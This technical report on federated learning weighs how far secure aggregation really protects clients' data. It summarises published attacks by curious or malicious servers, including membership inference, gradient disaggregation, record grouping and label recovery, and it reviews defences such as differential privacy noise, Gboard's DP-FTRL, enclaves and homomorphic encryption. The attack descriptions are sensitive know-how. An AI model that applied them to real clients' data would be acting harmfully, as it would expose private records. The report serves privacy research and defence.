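The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the gradients have a fairly regular shape. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the research supporting the second assumption excludes networks with ReLUs, which are very common. They therefore also estimated the leakage experimentally, using a neural network trained to detect dependence between an update and the sum. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32, one FedSGD round leaked less than 2% of the information in a client's batch of MNIST digits and less than 5% for CIFAR-10 photographs. With FedAvg, the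 leakage was below 0.1% of the information in the client's whole dataset.

Even leaks this small could include a complete image. By the same paper's estimate, a CIFAR-10 image contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of the information in a batch of 32 is about 2,245 bits, more than one image's worth. In the FedAvg test, each client held 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so 0.1% is equivalent to one image. The measurements don't show whether any image leaked in full.

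### Recognising one update in the sum

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, ask a narrower question. The server has two candidate updates, $x$ and $x'$, and wants to know which of them a client sent. It sees the client's update plus the sum of everyone else's, which it treats as noise. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent updates is close to a bell curve in many dimensions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of that noise, the difficulty of the test depends on a single number:

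$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x-x')^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-x')}$$

A larger $\Delta$ makes the candidates easier to tell apart. Suppose there are 100 other clients, the entries of an update vary independently, and the candidates differ in every entry by one standard deviation of a single client's values. The noise in each entry is then ten times as large as the difference, and $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{d}/10$ for a model with $d$ weights. The server's error rate therefore falls as the number of weights grows. With one weight, the server is wrong 48% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 100 weights it is wrong 31% of the time, with 2,500 weights 0.6%, and with 10,000 weights about once in 3.5 million attempts.

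Ngo and colleagues tested this on census records (ADULT) and handwritten digits (EMNIST). They divided each dataset among 100 clients, of which 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round, and used single-layer networks with 210 and 7,850 weights respectively. On ADULT, the server could keep both error rates (mistaking $x$ for $x'$ and the reverse) at about 0.5%, and it did even better on the digits. Increasing the group from 60 to 90 clients improved privacy only marginally. In terms of differential privacy, $\delta$ on ADULT was still above 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 7$, which is hardly a guarantee.

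The test favours the attacker in several ways. The server already has both candidates, and Ngo and colleagues chose the pair that was easiest to distinguish among thousands of simulated updates. The server also estimated the noise from 25,000 simulated updates, so it needs data similar to the clients' own. And the two candidates come from different local datasets of about 300 census records or 2,800 digits, so the result doesn't show that the server could detect a single record. But Ngo and colleagues attacked only the first round, when the server has the least information.

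The two papers seem to disagree because they measure different things. With 90 clients and 7,850 independently varying weights, the bell-curve part of Elkordy and colleagues' bound is about 63 bits. By their estimate of 567 bits per MNIST digit, a client's 2,800 digits contain about 1.6 million bits. The 63 bits are a negligible share of that, but one bit is enough to decide between two candidates.

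Mutual information is also an average, whereas differential privacy has to hold in the worst case, which is the relevant case for people with the most unusual data. Elkordy and colleagues give an example in which three clients' updates are zero in the entries where two possible updates of a fourth client differ. Anyone who sees the sum can then tell with certainty which one the fourth client sent, so differential privacy does not hold for any finite $\varepsilon$. They consider this very unlikely in practice, since clients with similar data have similar gradients. That is reasonable for digits divided at random among clients, but less so for text, where only one client in a round may have typed a rare name.

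### Solving for individual clients

Anonymity can fail when the server compares rounds with different participants. Suppose clients A, B and C each send an update that stays the same every time, and a different pair takes part in each of three rounds. The server sees sums of 13 for A and B, 12 for B and C, and 9 for A and C. Adding these sums counts each client twice, so the three updates total 34 / 2 = 17. Subtracting 13 leaves 4 for C, and the same calculation gives 5 for A and 8 for B. Replaying an enclave's aggregation also isolates an update by subtraction, but this method needs only the server's records of ordinary rounds.

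The calculation requires knowing who took part. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, show that the server can sometimes reconstruct this from the sums. They write the sums as

$$G = P\,U$$

where each row of $G$ is one round's sum, each row of $U$ is one client's update, and $P$ contains a 1 wherever a client took part in a round and a 0 elsewhere. Each client's column of zeros and ones has to be consistent with the observed sums. Many columns may be, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of rounds. An earlier method could handle only about 30 rounds.

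Lam and colleagues narrow the search with device analytics, the routine reports that operators use to find faults and protect battery life. Knowing that a phone trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10 rules out most of the possible columns. Lam and colleagues report exact reconstruction for up to thousands of clients. In their tests of scale, the updates were randomly generated and didn't change between rounds, a tenth of the clients took part in each round, and the analytics gave participation counts for every ten rounds.

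The assumption about participation records is easy to meet because the server in most systems chooses the clients and so knows who took part. The assumption that updates stay the same is much harder to meet. Lam and colleagues assume the attacker can keep the model fixed for several rounds, which goes beyond what an honest-but-curious server would do. They treat changes in the updates as noise and recover each client's average update, but this works less well the more the updates vary.

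In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) describe an attack in which the server infers one fact about each client, such as whether its data includes a particular image, without reconstructing whole updates. Using similar data of its own, the server trains a detector that reduces an update with thousands of entries to a single score. The score is a linear function of the update, so the score of the summed updates equals the sum of the clients' scores. The server can therefore solve for one number per client instead of thousands, which reduces the accumulation of errors. It trains a new detector for each round and gives more weight to the rounds in which the detector works well.

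In the main tests, 10 of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds of FedAvg, and five of the 50 had the property being sought. The server knew who took part and followed the protocol. Kerkouche and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is 80% if the server picks five clients and is right about four of them. When the server looked for a particular image, the score peaked at 79% in one test and 86% in another. The same method can identify clients that sabotage the training, so an operator might have a legitimate reason to use it.

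The attack reveals only what the server has thought to test for, and in the membership tests the server already had the image. The clients also held little data, for example 25 images each in some of the CIFAR-10 tests. Membership became harder to detect as the clients' datasets grew, because each image had less influence on the update.

### Grouping recovered records by client

In a consortium of hospitals, every client may take part in every round. Each sum then covers the same group, and there are no different combinations to solve for. Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023), in *SRATTA*, show that anonymity can fail even then, if the model begins with a fully connected layer of ReLU neurons. The attack has three steps:

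1. For each neuron and round, the server divides the change in the weights by the change in the bias, which recovers any record that activated the neuron alone. It keeps only results that look like real data, for instance those whose pixels all have permitted values. In the experiments, this filter never let a false record through.
2. The server looks for neurons whose change it can explain as a combination of a few recovered records. This shows which records activated each of those neurons.
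3. The server works out which of those records came from the same client.

The third step works because every client starts the round with the same weights, which the server knows. On each client, a neuron stays at its starting weights until some record activates it. Suppose records P, Q and R all contributed to a neuron's change, but only P activates the neuron at its starting weights. Q and R could activate it only after P had changed it, which happened only on P's client, so all three records must come from that client. The server can then link groups that share a record to assemble larger parts of a client's dataset.

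Marchand and colleagues tested the attack with five clients, each of which had 100 records and took five local steps per round. The combined score in the table is the share of records recovered multiplied by a measure of how well the attack grouped them, so a score of 1 means the attack recovered every record and grouped them all correctly.

| Data | Records recovered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
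| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 58.5% | 0.49 |
| DNA sequences | 51.6% | 0.23 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 47.6% | 0.28 |
| TCGA-BRCA (breast cancer patients) | 27.9% | 0.19 |

For these results, the attacker saw the models from 20 training runs with different learning rates. Data scientists often repeat training this way, but a single run would reveal less. Fully connected networks are also poor at recognising photographs, and the CIFAR-10 models were only about 26% accurate, so few people would use one for this. They are a more natural choice for tables of patient data, where the attack recovered the smallest share.

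The attack doesn't identify the source of any group of records, but an attacker who knows where one record came from also knows the source of the rest of its group. A hospital's competitor might be able to do this, since any client that receives the new model each round can carry out the attack.

Grouping doesn't depend on similarities between records, so it works about as well when the clients' data are alike as when they differ. However, it requires more than one local step. With a single step, as in FedSGD, the neuron processes every record at its starting weights, so the order of activation provides no information. Extra local steps therefore make it possible to group records, although they also make the records harder to recover.

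### Labels in the sum

The sum can also reveal how many examples of each class the clients trained on. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last layer's bias for class $i$, averaged over $m$ examples, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \bar p_i - \frac{m_i}{m}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples with that label and $\bar p_i$ is the average probability that the model gave it. If several clients with equal batches take part in a FedSGD round, their batches act as one large batch. An untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1. If a round covers 100 images and the averaged gradient for the digit 7 is −0.05, about 15 of the images are sevens. Later in training, the server has to estimate $\bar p_i$, which makes the count less certain.

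This gives only the total for the group. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that learns each client's labels, but it needs a malicious server that sends each client a different model. The server alters one normalisation layer to fix the values that enter and leave the last layer, whatever images the client has. It can then separate the clients' bias gradients by solving a system of linear equations. The attack recovered every client's labels with 100% accuracy on several image collections and networks, all with FedSGD. Like the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, it relies on manipulated models, and comparing hashes of the model would stop it.

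Totals can be sensitive in a small group. If three hospitals train a classifier and the total count for a rare disease is zero, none of them had a patient with that disease in the round. If the count isn't zero and only one of them treats the disease, anyone who sees the total knows that the patients are at that hospital.

### Four clients and a vision transformer

Many systems now fine-tune a large existing model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The update therefore has far fewer entries than the model. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) tested whether such updates reveal less, using vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. With ordinary LoRA, gradient inversion often returned the patches in the wrong places, because the weights that encode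 position aren't trained and the update contains no gradient for them.

In the attack by Badiya and colleagues, the server prescribes a model with trainable position weights in every layer. They call this server honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture and the change doesn't reduce accuracy. That stretches the term, since the server chooses a design that leaks more. The attack also assumes that the server knows the labels and has an image generator trained on similar pictures.

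They then combined the gradients of four clients with secure aggregation. With one CIFAR-10 image per client, the reconstructions scored 0.593 on SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.132 without the trainable position weights. The table compares these results with those from the same attack on a single client with the same total number of images in its batch.

| Images in the gradient | One client, no secure aggregation | Four clients, secure aggregation |
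|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.593 |
| 16 | 0.244 | 0.247 |

The scores in the two columns are almost the same. For this attack, secure aggregation among four clients blurs the data about as much as quadrupling the batch size does. With 32 images from a single client, the score fell to 0.110, so a round with hundreds of clients would probably defeat the attack.

### Group size, batch size and repeated participation

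A larger group helps against every attack described here, but to different degrees. The information bound falls in proportion to the number of clients, counting only those that stay in the round and don't collude with the server. The $\Delta$ in Ngo and colleagues' test falls only with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many clients. They conclude that the group has to be large compared with the number of weights. For a model with millions of weights, no realistic round is large enough. Solving for individual clients also gets harder as the group grows. When Kerkouche and colleagues increased the number of clients from 50 to 200 in a test that looked for saboteurs, the F1 score of a method based on gradient disaggregation fell from 100% to 21%, while their own method's score fell less.

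Larger batches mainly protect individual records. In FedSGD rounds with more than 20 clients, Elkordy and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 16 to 256 images cut the leakage from about 12% of a CIFAR-10 batch to under 1%. However, batch size affects only the first of the two terms in their bound. *SRATTA* still recovered more than a tenth of the records with batches of 32 or with 20 local steps.

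Leakage grows with every round a client joins, and in experiments by Elkordy and colleagues it grew roughly linearly. Because FedAvg needs fewer rounds than FedSGD, it can be the safer choice even if it leaks more per round. By the time it reached 85% accuracy on MNIST, FedAvg had leaked 0.058% of a client's data in total, compared with 0.11% for FedSGD.

When the server chooses only some clients for each round, each client contributes to fewer sums, but each sum hides it among fewer clients. If the server picks $K$ of $N$ clients at random in each of $T$ rounds, a client takes part in about $TK/N$ rounds. The bound per round is roughly proportional to $1/K$, so $K$ cancels out and the total is roughly proportional to $T/N$. For 50 hospitals that all take part in 300 rounds, $T/N$ is 6. For a million phones and 5,000 rounds, it is 0.005, so the total is about 1,200 times lower for the same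 model and batch size. With 1,000 participants per round, each phone joins about five rounds. Kerkouche and colleagues' method would need about two million rounds, twice the number of phones.

Hospitals can't get the same protection by changing which of them join each round. If the participants vary, the server can solve for individual hospitals' updates. If all of them join every round, an attack like *SRATTA* may still group their records by hospital.

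## Protections that act before encryption

Masks, homomorphic encryption and server enclaves do not prevent data from leaking on the client before encryption or through the aggregate. Random noise can reduce both leaks, depending on where in the computation it is added. Training inside an enclave on the client, or on encrypted data, addresses only the leak on the client, because the resulting aggregate reveals as much as one from ordinary training.

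### Clipping and Gaussian noise

Noise can hide a contribution only if the contribution has a limited size, so the first step is clipping. The length $\|x\|$ of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If it exceeds a chosen bound $C$, the client scales the whole update down:

$$\bar x = x \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|x\|}\right)$$

The update $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so with $C = 2.5$ it becomes $(1.5, 2)$. Adding or removing one client now changes the sum by at most $C$. The second step adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every entry of the sum, with mean zero and standard deviation $zC$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier.

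The strength of the guarantee depends on $z$. For repeated sums, it is convenient to measure privacy by a number $\rho$ (rho), from a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy. One noisy sum has $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$, and the values for successive sums add up. A standard formula converts the total into the more familiar $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

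With $z = 2$, one sum has $\rho = 0.125$, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2.5 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Ten such sums together have $\rho = 1.25$ and an $\varepsilon$ of at most 8.8.

The clipping bound $C$ affects accuracy because a low bound removes useful information and a high one requires more noise for the same $z$. When Wei and colleagues clipped the gradients of single photographs from CIFAR-10, accuracy was 40.8% with $C = 0.5$, 63.3% with $C = 4$ and 61.1% with $C = 8$.

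### Noise on each training example

Fed-CDP, the method that Wei and colleagues proposed alongside their leakage experiment, puts the noise as early as possible. In every local training step, the client does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of each example separately, one layer at a time.
2. It clips each layer's gradient to length $C$.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry.
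4. It averages the noisy gradients of the batch and updates its weights.

The client has to treat every layer this way, because noise in one layer's gradient doesn't protect the others.

By default, $C = 4$ and $\sigma = 6$, so the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 24, while the gradient of the entire layer has a length of at most 4. In a layer with 1,000 weights, the noise is about 190 times as long as the longest possible gradient. This hides almost all the information that gradient inversion needs, which is why the attack failed in the experiment. Training still works because the noise is independent each time and largely averages out over many examples, steps, clients and rounds.

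The table gives accuracy on MNIST digits for different numbers of clients. The last column is for a variant that lowers $C$ from 6 to 2 over 100 rounds, because gradients shrink as the model improves. A lower $C$ requires less noise.

| Clients (share in each round) | No noise | Noise on the finished update | Noise on each example | Decreasing noise on each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 92.4% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
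| 1,000 (10%) | 98.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| 10,000 (50%) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% |

The noise lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points with five clients in a round, but by almost nothing with thousands. The loss is larger on harder images than on digits. With Fed-CDP's default settings, accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 64.9% on the LFW faces.

Fed-CDP also takes longer because it computes a separate gradient for each example, while training software normally computes one for a whole batch. A local step took 22.4 milliseconds instead of 6.8 on MNIST, and 131.5 instead of 32.5 on CIFAR-10. At 100 local steps per round, that adds about 1.6 seconds for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues measured this on a computer with a desktop graphics card, so a phone would take longer. Adding noise only to the finished update took hardly any extra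 time.

For MNIST, Wei and colleagues report $\varepsilon = 0.82$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ after 100 rounds. This figure is low partly because each step uses a random 1% of the data, and an observer of the final model doesn't know which examples a step used. An intruder who reads the noisy gradients one by one on the client doesn't have that uncertainty. If the client takes part in all 100 rounds and uses each example once per round, the values of $\rho$ add up to $100/(2 \times 6^2) = 1.39$, even counting only one layer, which gives a bound on $\varepsilon$ of about 9. The noise still makes any single gradient very hard to invert, but the published figure doesn't apply to the type 2 attacker that Fed-CDP is meant to stop.

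They also report the same $\varepsilon$ for a whole client as for one example, which seems unjustified. The noise is large enough to hide one image, but an MNIST client holds 500 images, which together can change the model far more than one can.

### Noise on the finished update in Gboard

The training method for Gboard's language models protects a device's entire contribution. The phone clips its finished update, and the server adds noise after combining the updates. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes rounds of at least 6,500 phones with a noise multiplier of $z = 7$, which is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the clipping bound. A clipping bound of 5 worked well in a test for British English. With that bound, each draw of noise has a standard deviation of 35, which falls to about 0.005 when the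 server divides the sum by 6,500.

Larger rounds allow more noise without making the model worse. Xu and colleagues found that rounds of 500 phones with $z = 0.54$ produced models about as good as rounds of 6,500 phones with $z = 7$. The average update contains the same amount of noise in both cases, but the total noise in the larger round is 13 times as large relative to one phone's contribution.

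Many methods achieve a low $\varepsilon$ by choosing participants at random. Google can't easily do this, because it has little control over when phones are available. It instead uses DP-FTRL, an algorithm that adds noise to the running total of all updates since training began. Successive rounds share some of the same random draws, so the noise builds up slowly. The privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass before it takes part again. A timer on the phone keeps it from training again for two to six days.

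The table lists some of the models for next-word prediction. The last column uses the conversion formula above with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. More exact calculations give values about a tenth lower.

| Model | Estimated devices | Rounds | Most rounds for one device | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 14.9 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
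| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | 12.3 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| Spanish (Spain), with secure aggregation | 4.21 million | 1,750 | 4 | 0.52 | 7.4 |

The guarantee for US English improved because the newer model needed half as many rounds and used each phone at most twice, not because of secure aggregation. For Spanish, the version with secure aggregation let a phone take part four times instead of three and has the weaker guarantee. The value for Portugal is high because a small population makes it hard to keep the same phones from returning.

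All these guarantees are per device, so someone who types on two phones gets less protection. Even at $\varepsilon = 5$, an observer's confidence that a phone took part can rise from 50% to 99%. Xu and colleagues point out that their values of $\rho$ are lower than the 2.6 that the US Census Bureau used.

### Small shares of noise on many clients

A server that adds the noise itself sees the exact sum first. In local differential privacy, each client instead adds enough noise to hide its own update before sending it, but the sum then contains far too much noise. Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each client adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the noisy sum.

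Suppose 100 clients each hold one number, clipped to between −10 and 10, and the sum needs $z = 2$, which means noise with a standard deviation of 20. When independent random numbers are added, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) also add. The total variance of 400 is therefore split among the 100 clients, and each adds noise with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2. Client A, whose update is 5, might draw −3 and pass 2 to the masking protocol. With local differential privacy, each client would need noise with a standard deviation of 20. The variances would add up to 40,000, giving the sum a standard deviation of 200, ten times as much noise as necessary.

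| Situation | Noise hidden from the server (standard deviation) | $\varepsilon$ at most, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 clients add their shares | 20 | 2.5 |
| 36 clients drop out or tell the server their shares | 16 | 3.2 |
| The server reads one client's message, or invents the other 99 clients | 2 | 36 |

Clients can prepare for dropouts and collusion by adding slightly more noise. If the noise from 64 honest clients must reach a total variance of 400, each client needs a standard deviation of 2.5, since $64 \times 2.5^2 = 400$. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to three servers that jointly compute the sum. Each server adds noise with half of the required variance, so if one subtracts its own noise, the other two still provide the full variance.

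Masks work with whole numbers, so the noise must also be in whole numbers. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use a version of the bell curve that produces only whole numbers. The sum of several such draws doesn't have exactly the same kind of distribution, but they show the difference is extremely small for the settings of interest.

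If the server can invent clients, Google's white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* is too optimistic in describing distributed noise as an extra layer of protection "even against a malicious server", as the last row of the table illustrates. The white paper also mentions distributed noise in connection with the US English model above, but Xu and colleagues say their analysis covers only noise added by the server. The value of 0.25 therefore does not measure protection from the server itself.

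Some systems described as distributed differential privacy add the full noise locally. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client adds local noise to its gradient and then splits the noisy gradient among several intermediate servers. The paper reports much higher accuracy than with local noise alone. But splitting a number into shares doesn't remove any noise, so the same amount of noise should give the same accuracy. The advantage of the design is that a client's own noise still protects it if all the servers collude.

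### Checking that the noise is there

A phone can't tell from the finished model whether the server added the promised noise. An attested program in an enclave can help, as in Google's Confidential Federated Computations, but DP-FTRL makes this harder because its noise is correlated across rounds. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, explain that a malicious server could repeat a round with clients it controls, learn about the noise from earlier rounds, and remove it from earlier results. An honest client wouldn't notice because it isn't part of the repeated round.

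Takagi and Hasegawa combine an enclave on the server with random checks by clients. In each round, the enclave produces a signed proof of which clients took part and which noise it used. A few randomly chosen clients, the auditors, check that this proof follows on from the previous state, and the enclave completes the aggregation only if they agree. To pass off a false history, the server would need to control enough of the auditors. If a tenth of all clients were corrupt and a forgery required all eight auditors to be corrupt, the chance of success would be $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. Takagi and Hasegawa report the same order of magnitude for their system.

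Each auditor does little work, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of clients. But the calculation depends on most registered clients being real, and an attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign false proofs without running the enclave.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) gives up secrecy altogether. It runs training in "exclaves", protected environments whose operator can read everything inside but can't change the computation. For every step of training, the hardware signs a record of the input, the program and the output. An auditor can connect these records into a complete history of the model and check, for example, that the clients cleaned their data as agreed and that the server included every client's update. The signing key stays in a separate security processor that software can't reach. Training on the prototype was less than 12% slower than without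 protection. However, the prototype ran on existing AMD hardware and offers slightly weaker guarantees than the full design, which requires firmware changes.

Such records can prove that a program added noise, but noise protects only against people who don't know its value. If the operator of an exclave can read its memory, they can read the noise and subtract it. The proof is therefore useful to people who later receive the model, but it doesn't protect a client from the server's operator. An audit that protects against the operator needs an environment that also keeps the noise secret, with the hardware risks that involves.

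### Noise and sabotaged updates

Clipping makes sabotage harder, because no client can shift the sum by more than $C$, but adding noise on the client makes it easier. In the example with 100 clients, each share of noise had a standard deviation of $0.2C$. If an update has a million entries, an honest client's noisy update therefore has a length of about $0.2C \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or $200C$. Any size limit that accepts honest updates also accepts a malicious one of nearly that length, unless the client can prove separately that it clipped its update before adding the noise.

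A server enclave can avoid this conflict by checking the individual updates before adding noise to their sum. An enclave on the client can ensure that the client runs the agreed training program, including the clipping. But *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) points out that this doesn't stop the client from training on manipulated data.

Defences against curious servers and against saboteurs can also interfere with each other. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) study a client that sends manipulated updates to reconstruct other clients' data. They tested client-side privacy noise combined with aggregation rules that filter out suspicious updates. In some cases, a badly chosen defence improved the attacker's reconstructed images by 10–15% compared with no defence. A consortium that wants both kinds of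 protection should therefore test them together.

### Training inside a phone's protected area

Most phones have processors with Arm's TrustZone, which divides the device into a normal world for the operating system and apps and a secure world for sensitive programs. If training takes place in the secure world, an attacker who controls the normal world can't read the gradients. The main obstacle is the secure world's limited memory. Ait Messaoud and colleagues put the typical amount at 3 to 5 megabytes, and the board used in *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) has 16 megabytes. The smallest Gboard language model has 2.4 million weights, which take up almost 10 megabytes at four bytes each, and its gradient takes up the same amount again.

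PPFL therefore trains one layer at a time:

1. The enclave on the phone trains the first layer, together with a small temporary classifier that turns the layer's output into a prediction.
2. It encrypts the result and sends it to an enclave on the server, which averages the results of all clients.
3. When the layer stops improving, the server publishes it and the phones move it to the normal world.
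4. The phones run their data through the finished layers in the normal world and pass the output to the enclave, which trains the next layer.

PPFL used at most 14.6% more processor time, 18.3% more memory and 21.2% more energy than layer-by-layer training without an enclave. These figures exclude the overhead of training the layers separately, which is much higher. The table compares the time Mo and colleagues measured for one round of training the whole network at once with the time PPFL needed for one round of every layer.

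| Network | Whole network, no enclave | All layers with PPFL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 45 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes | 2.4 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1 hour 3 minutes | 3 hours 59 minutes | 3.8 |
| VGG9 | 48 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes | 7.6 |

PPFL sometimes needs fewer rounds than ordinary training, because the first layers and a classifier can be accurate enough on their own. On evenly distributed data, it matched the accuracy of 150 ordinary rounds after 97 rounds with AlexNet, but needed 171 with VGG9. Starting from a public model and training only the last layers in the enclave has much lower overhead, adding less than 7% to processor time and about 5% to energy use.

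Gradient inversion produced only noise against PPFL, as expected, since the attacker has no gradients. The precision of an attack that tests whether an image was in the training data fell from 87% to 51%, about the same as guessing. This second result depends on keeping the last layer inside the enclaves even after training, so the developers couldn't publish the whole model without losing that protection.

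Protecting only some layers saves time. Ait Messaoud and colleagues stopped gradient inversion by hiding the second layer and membership tests by hiding the last. They had to change the protected layers from round to round to counter a third attack, which infers a general property of the training data. Their system trained up to 56% faster than an earlier one that could protect only neighbouring layers. But like partial encryption, this approach relies on knowing which attacks to expect.

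Mo and colleagues assume that the attacker has full administrator rights on the phone, but exclude side channels, physical attacks and flaws in the enclave's own software. These exclusions matter because the enclave shares a processor with the software it is meant to guard against. In *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) describe many side-channel attacks on enclaves, including some aimed specifically at machine learning. They also note that everything in TrustZone's secure world has to be trustworthy, including its operating system and the other programs there.

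The larger problem is that PPFL, like the system of Ait Messaoud and colleagues, keeps the training data in the normal world, where an attacker with administrator rights can copy it before it enters the enclave.

### Training on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption can also protect the training itself. In POSEIDON, a research system for groups of organisations, the participants share a threshold key and keep the model's weights encrypted throughout training. Each participant still uses its own data unencrypted.

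The single neuron from the beginning of the report shows why this protects the gradient. The participant has the input $(2, 5)$ and encrypted weights. It can multiply the encrypted weights by 2 and 5 and add the results to get an encrypted $z$, without decrypting anything. From this it computes an encrypted $c$, the rate at which the loss changes with $z$. The weight gradient is $c$ times the input, so the participant multiplies the encrypted $c$ by 2 and by 5. If $c$ is 0.3, the result is an encryption of $(0.6, 1.5)$, which nobody can read without the key. The gradient is never readable on the client, so leaks of types 1 and 2 can't occur.

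Computing on encrypted data takes far more computation than encrypting a finished update. Adding ciphertexts takes little computation, but multiplying them increases the error they contain, and after several multiplications the participants have to refresh the ciphertexts before continuing. Encrypted computation also supports only addition and multiplication. A ReLU depends on whether its input is negative, so the participants replace it with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range.

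Mo and colleagues call fully homomorphic encryption impractical for mobile devices, and Duy and colleagues say its overhead has led many researchers to use enclaves instead. Both judgements date from 2021, but more recent measurements don't suggest that phones can run it. In the hybrid system of Correia and colleagues, even a cloud machine converted encrypted updates slowly, and training involves many more operations than that conversion.

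The method is therefore most feasible for a few hospitals or banks that have permanent servers, want to train a small network and can accept slow training. They also need to be online at the same time, because refreshing ciphertexts and decrypting under a threshold key require their cooperation. Once decrypted, the finished model reveals as much about its training data as one trained without encryption, so they may still need to add noise.

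### An intruder who controls the whole device

Suppose an intruder fully controls one client's operating system during training, and so can read files, watch the memory and change programs. The table shows what each method still protects.

| Method | What the intruder can read | What remains protected |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on each example | The data, the exact gradients and the noise | What others can learn from noisy updates the client has already sent |
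| Noise added by the server | The data and the exact update | What others can learn from the published model |
| Shares of noise on many clients | The data, the exact update and this client's share | The other clients, whose shares remain secret |
| Client enclave, with the data outside | The data | The gradients, if the enclave holds |
| Client enclave, with the data encrypted outside | Neither data nor gradients, if the enclave holds | The data and the gradients, apart from side channels |
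| Training with encrypted weights | The data and one share of the key | The model and the other participants' contributions |

Noise can't protect the client's data from this intruder, even in Fed-CDP. The client has to compute a gradient before adding noise to it, so the exact gradient is in memory for a moment. Fed-CDP makes that moment very short, which helps against someone who can read only occasional fragments of memory. An intruder who controls the software can also turn the noise off.

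However, noise can prevent a reconstruction if the intruder arrives after training, when the client has deleted its data but still has a copy of the update. The client must also have deleted the random numbers and any seed that produced them, because the intruder could otherwise subtract the noise.

Other clients are generally safe from an intruder on one device. When the noise is split into 100 shares, losing one reduces the standard deviation from 20 to 19.9. With a threshold key, the intruder needs all the other key shares to decrypt anything.

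Only an enclave that receives the data in encrypted form can keep the client's own data from the intruder. This is difficult on a phone, where the intruder can record text as the user types it, before it reaches any enclave. It is easier in a hospital, where another system can encrypt patient records before they reach the machine that trains on them. The hospital's servers also aren't limited to 16 megabytes. Guo and colleagues mention an existing design that runs federated learning inside protected virtual machines, using Nvidia graphics processors with their own enclaves. A hospital using this design would depend on kinds of hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken since 2025, but it would control who has physical access to the machine.
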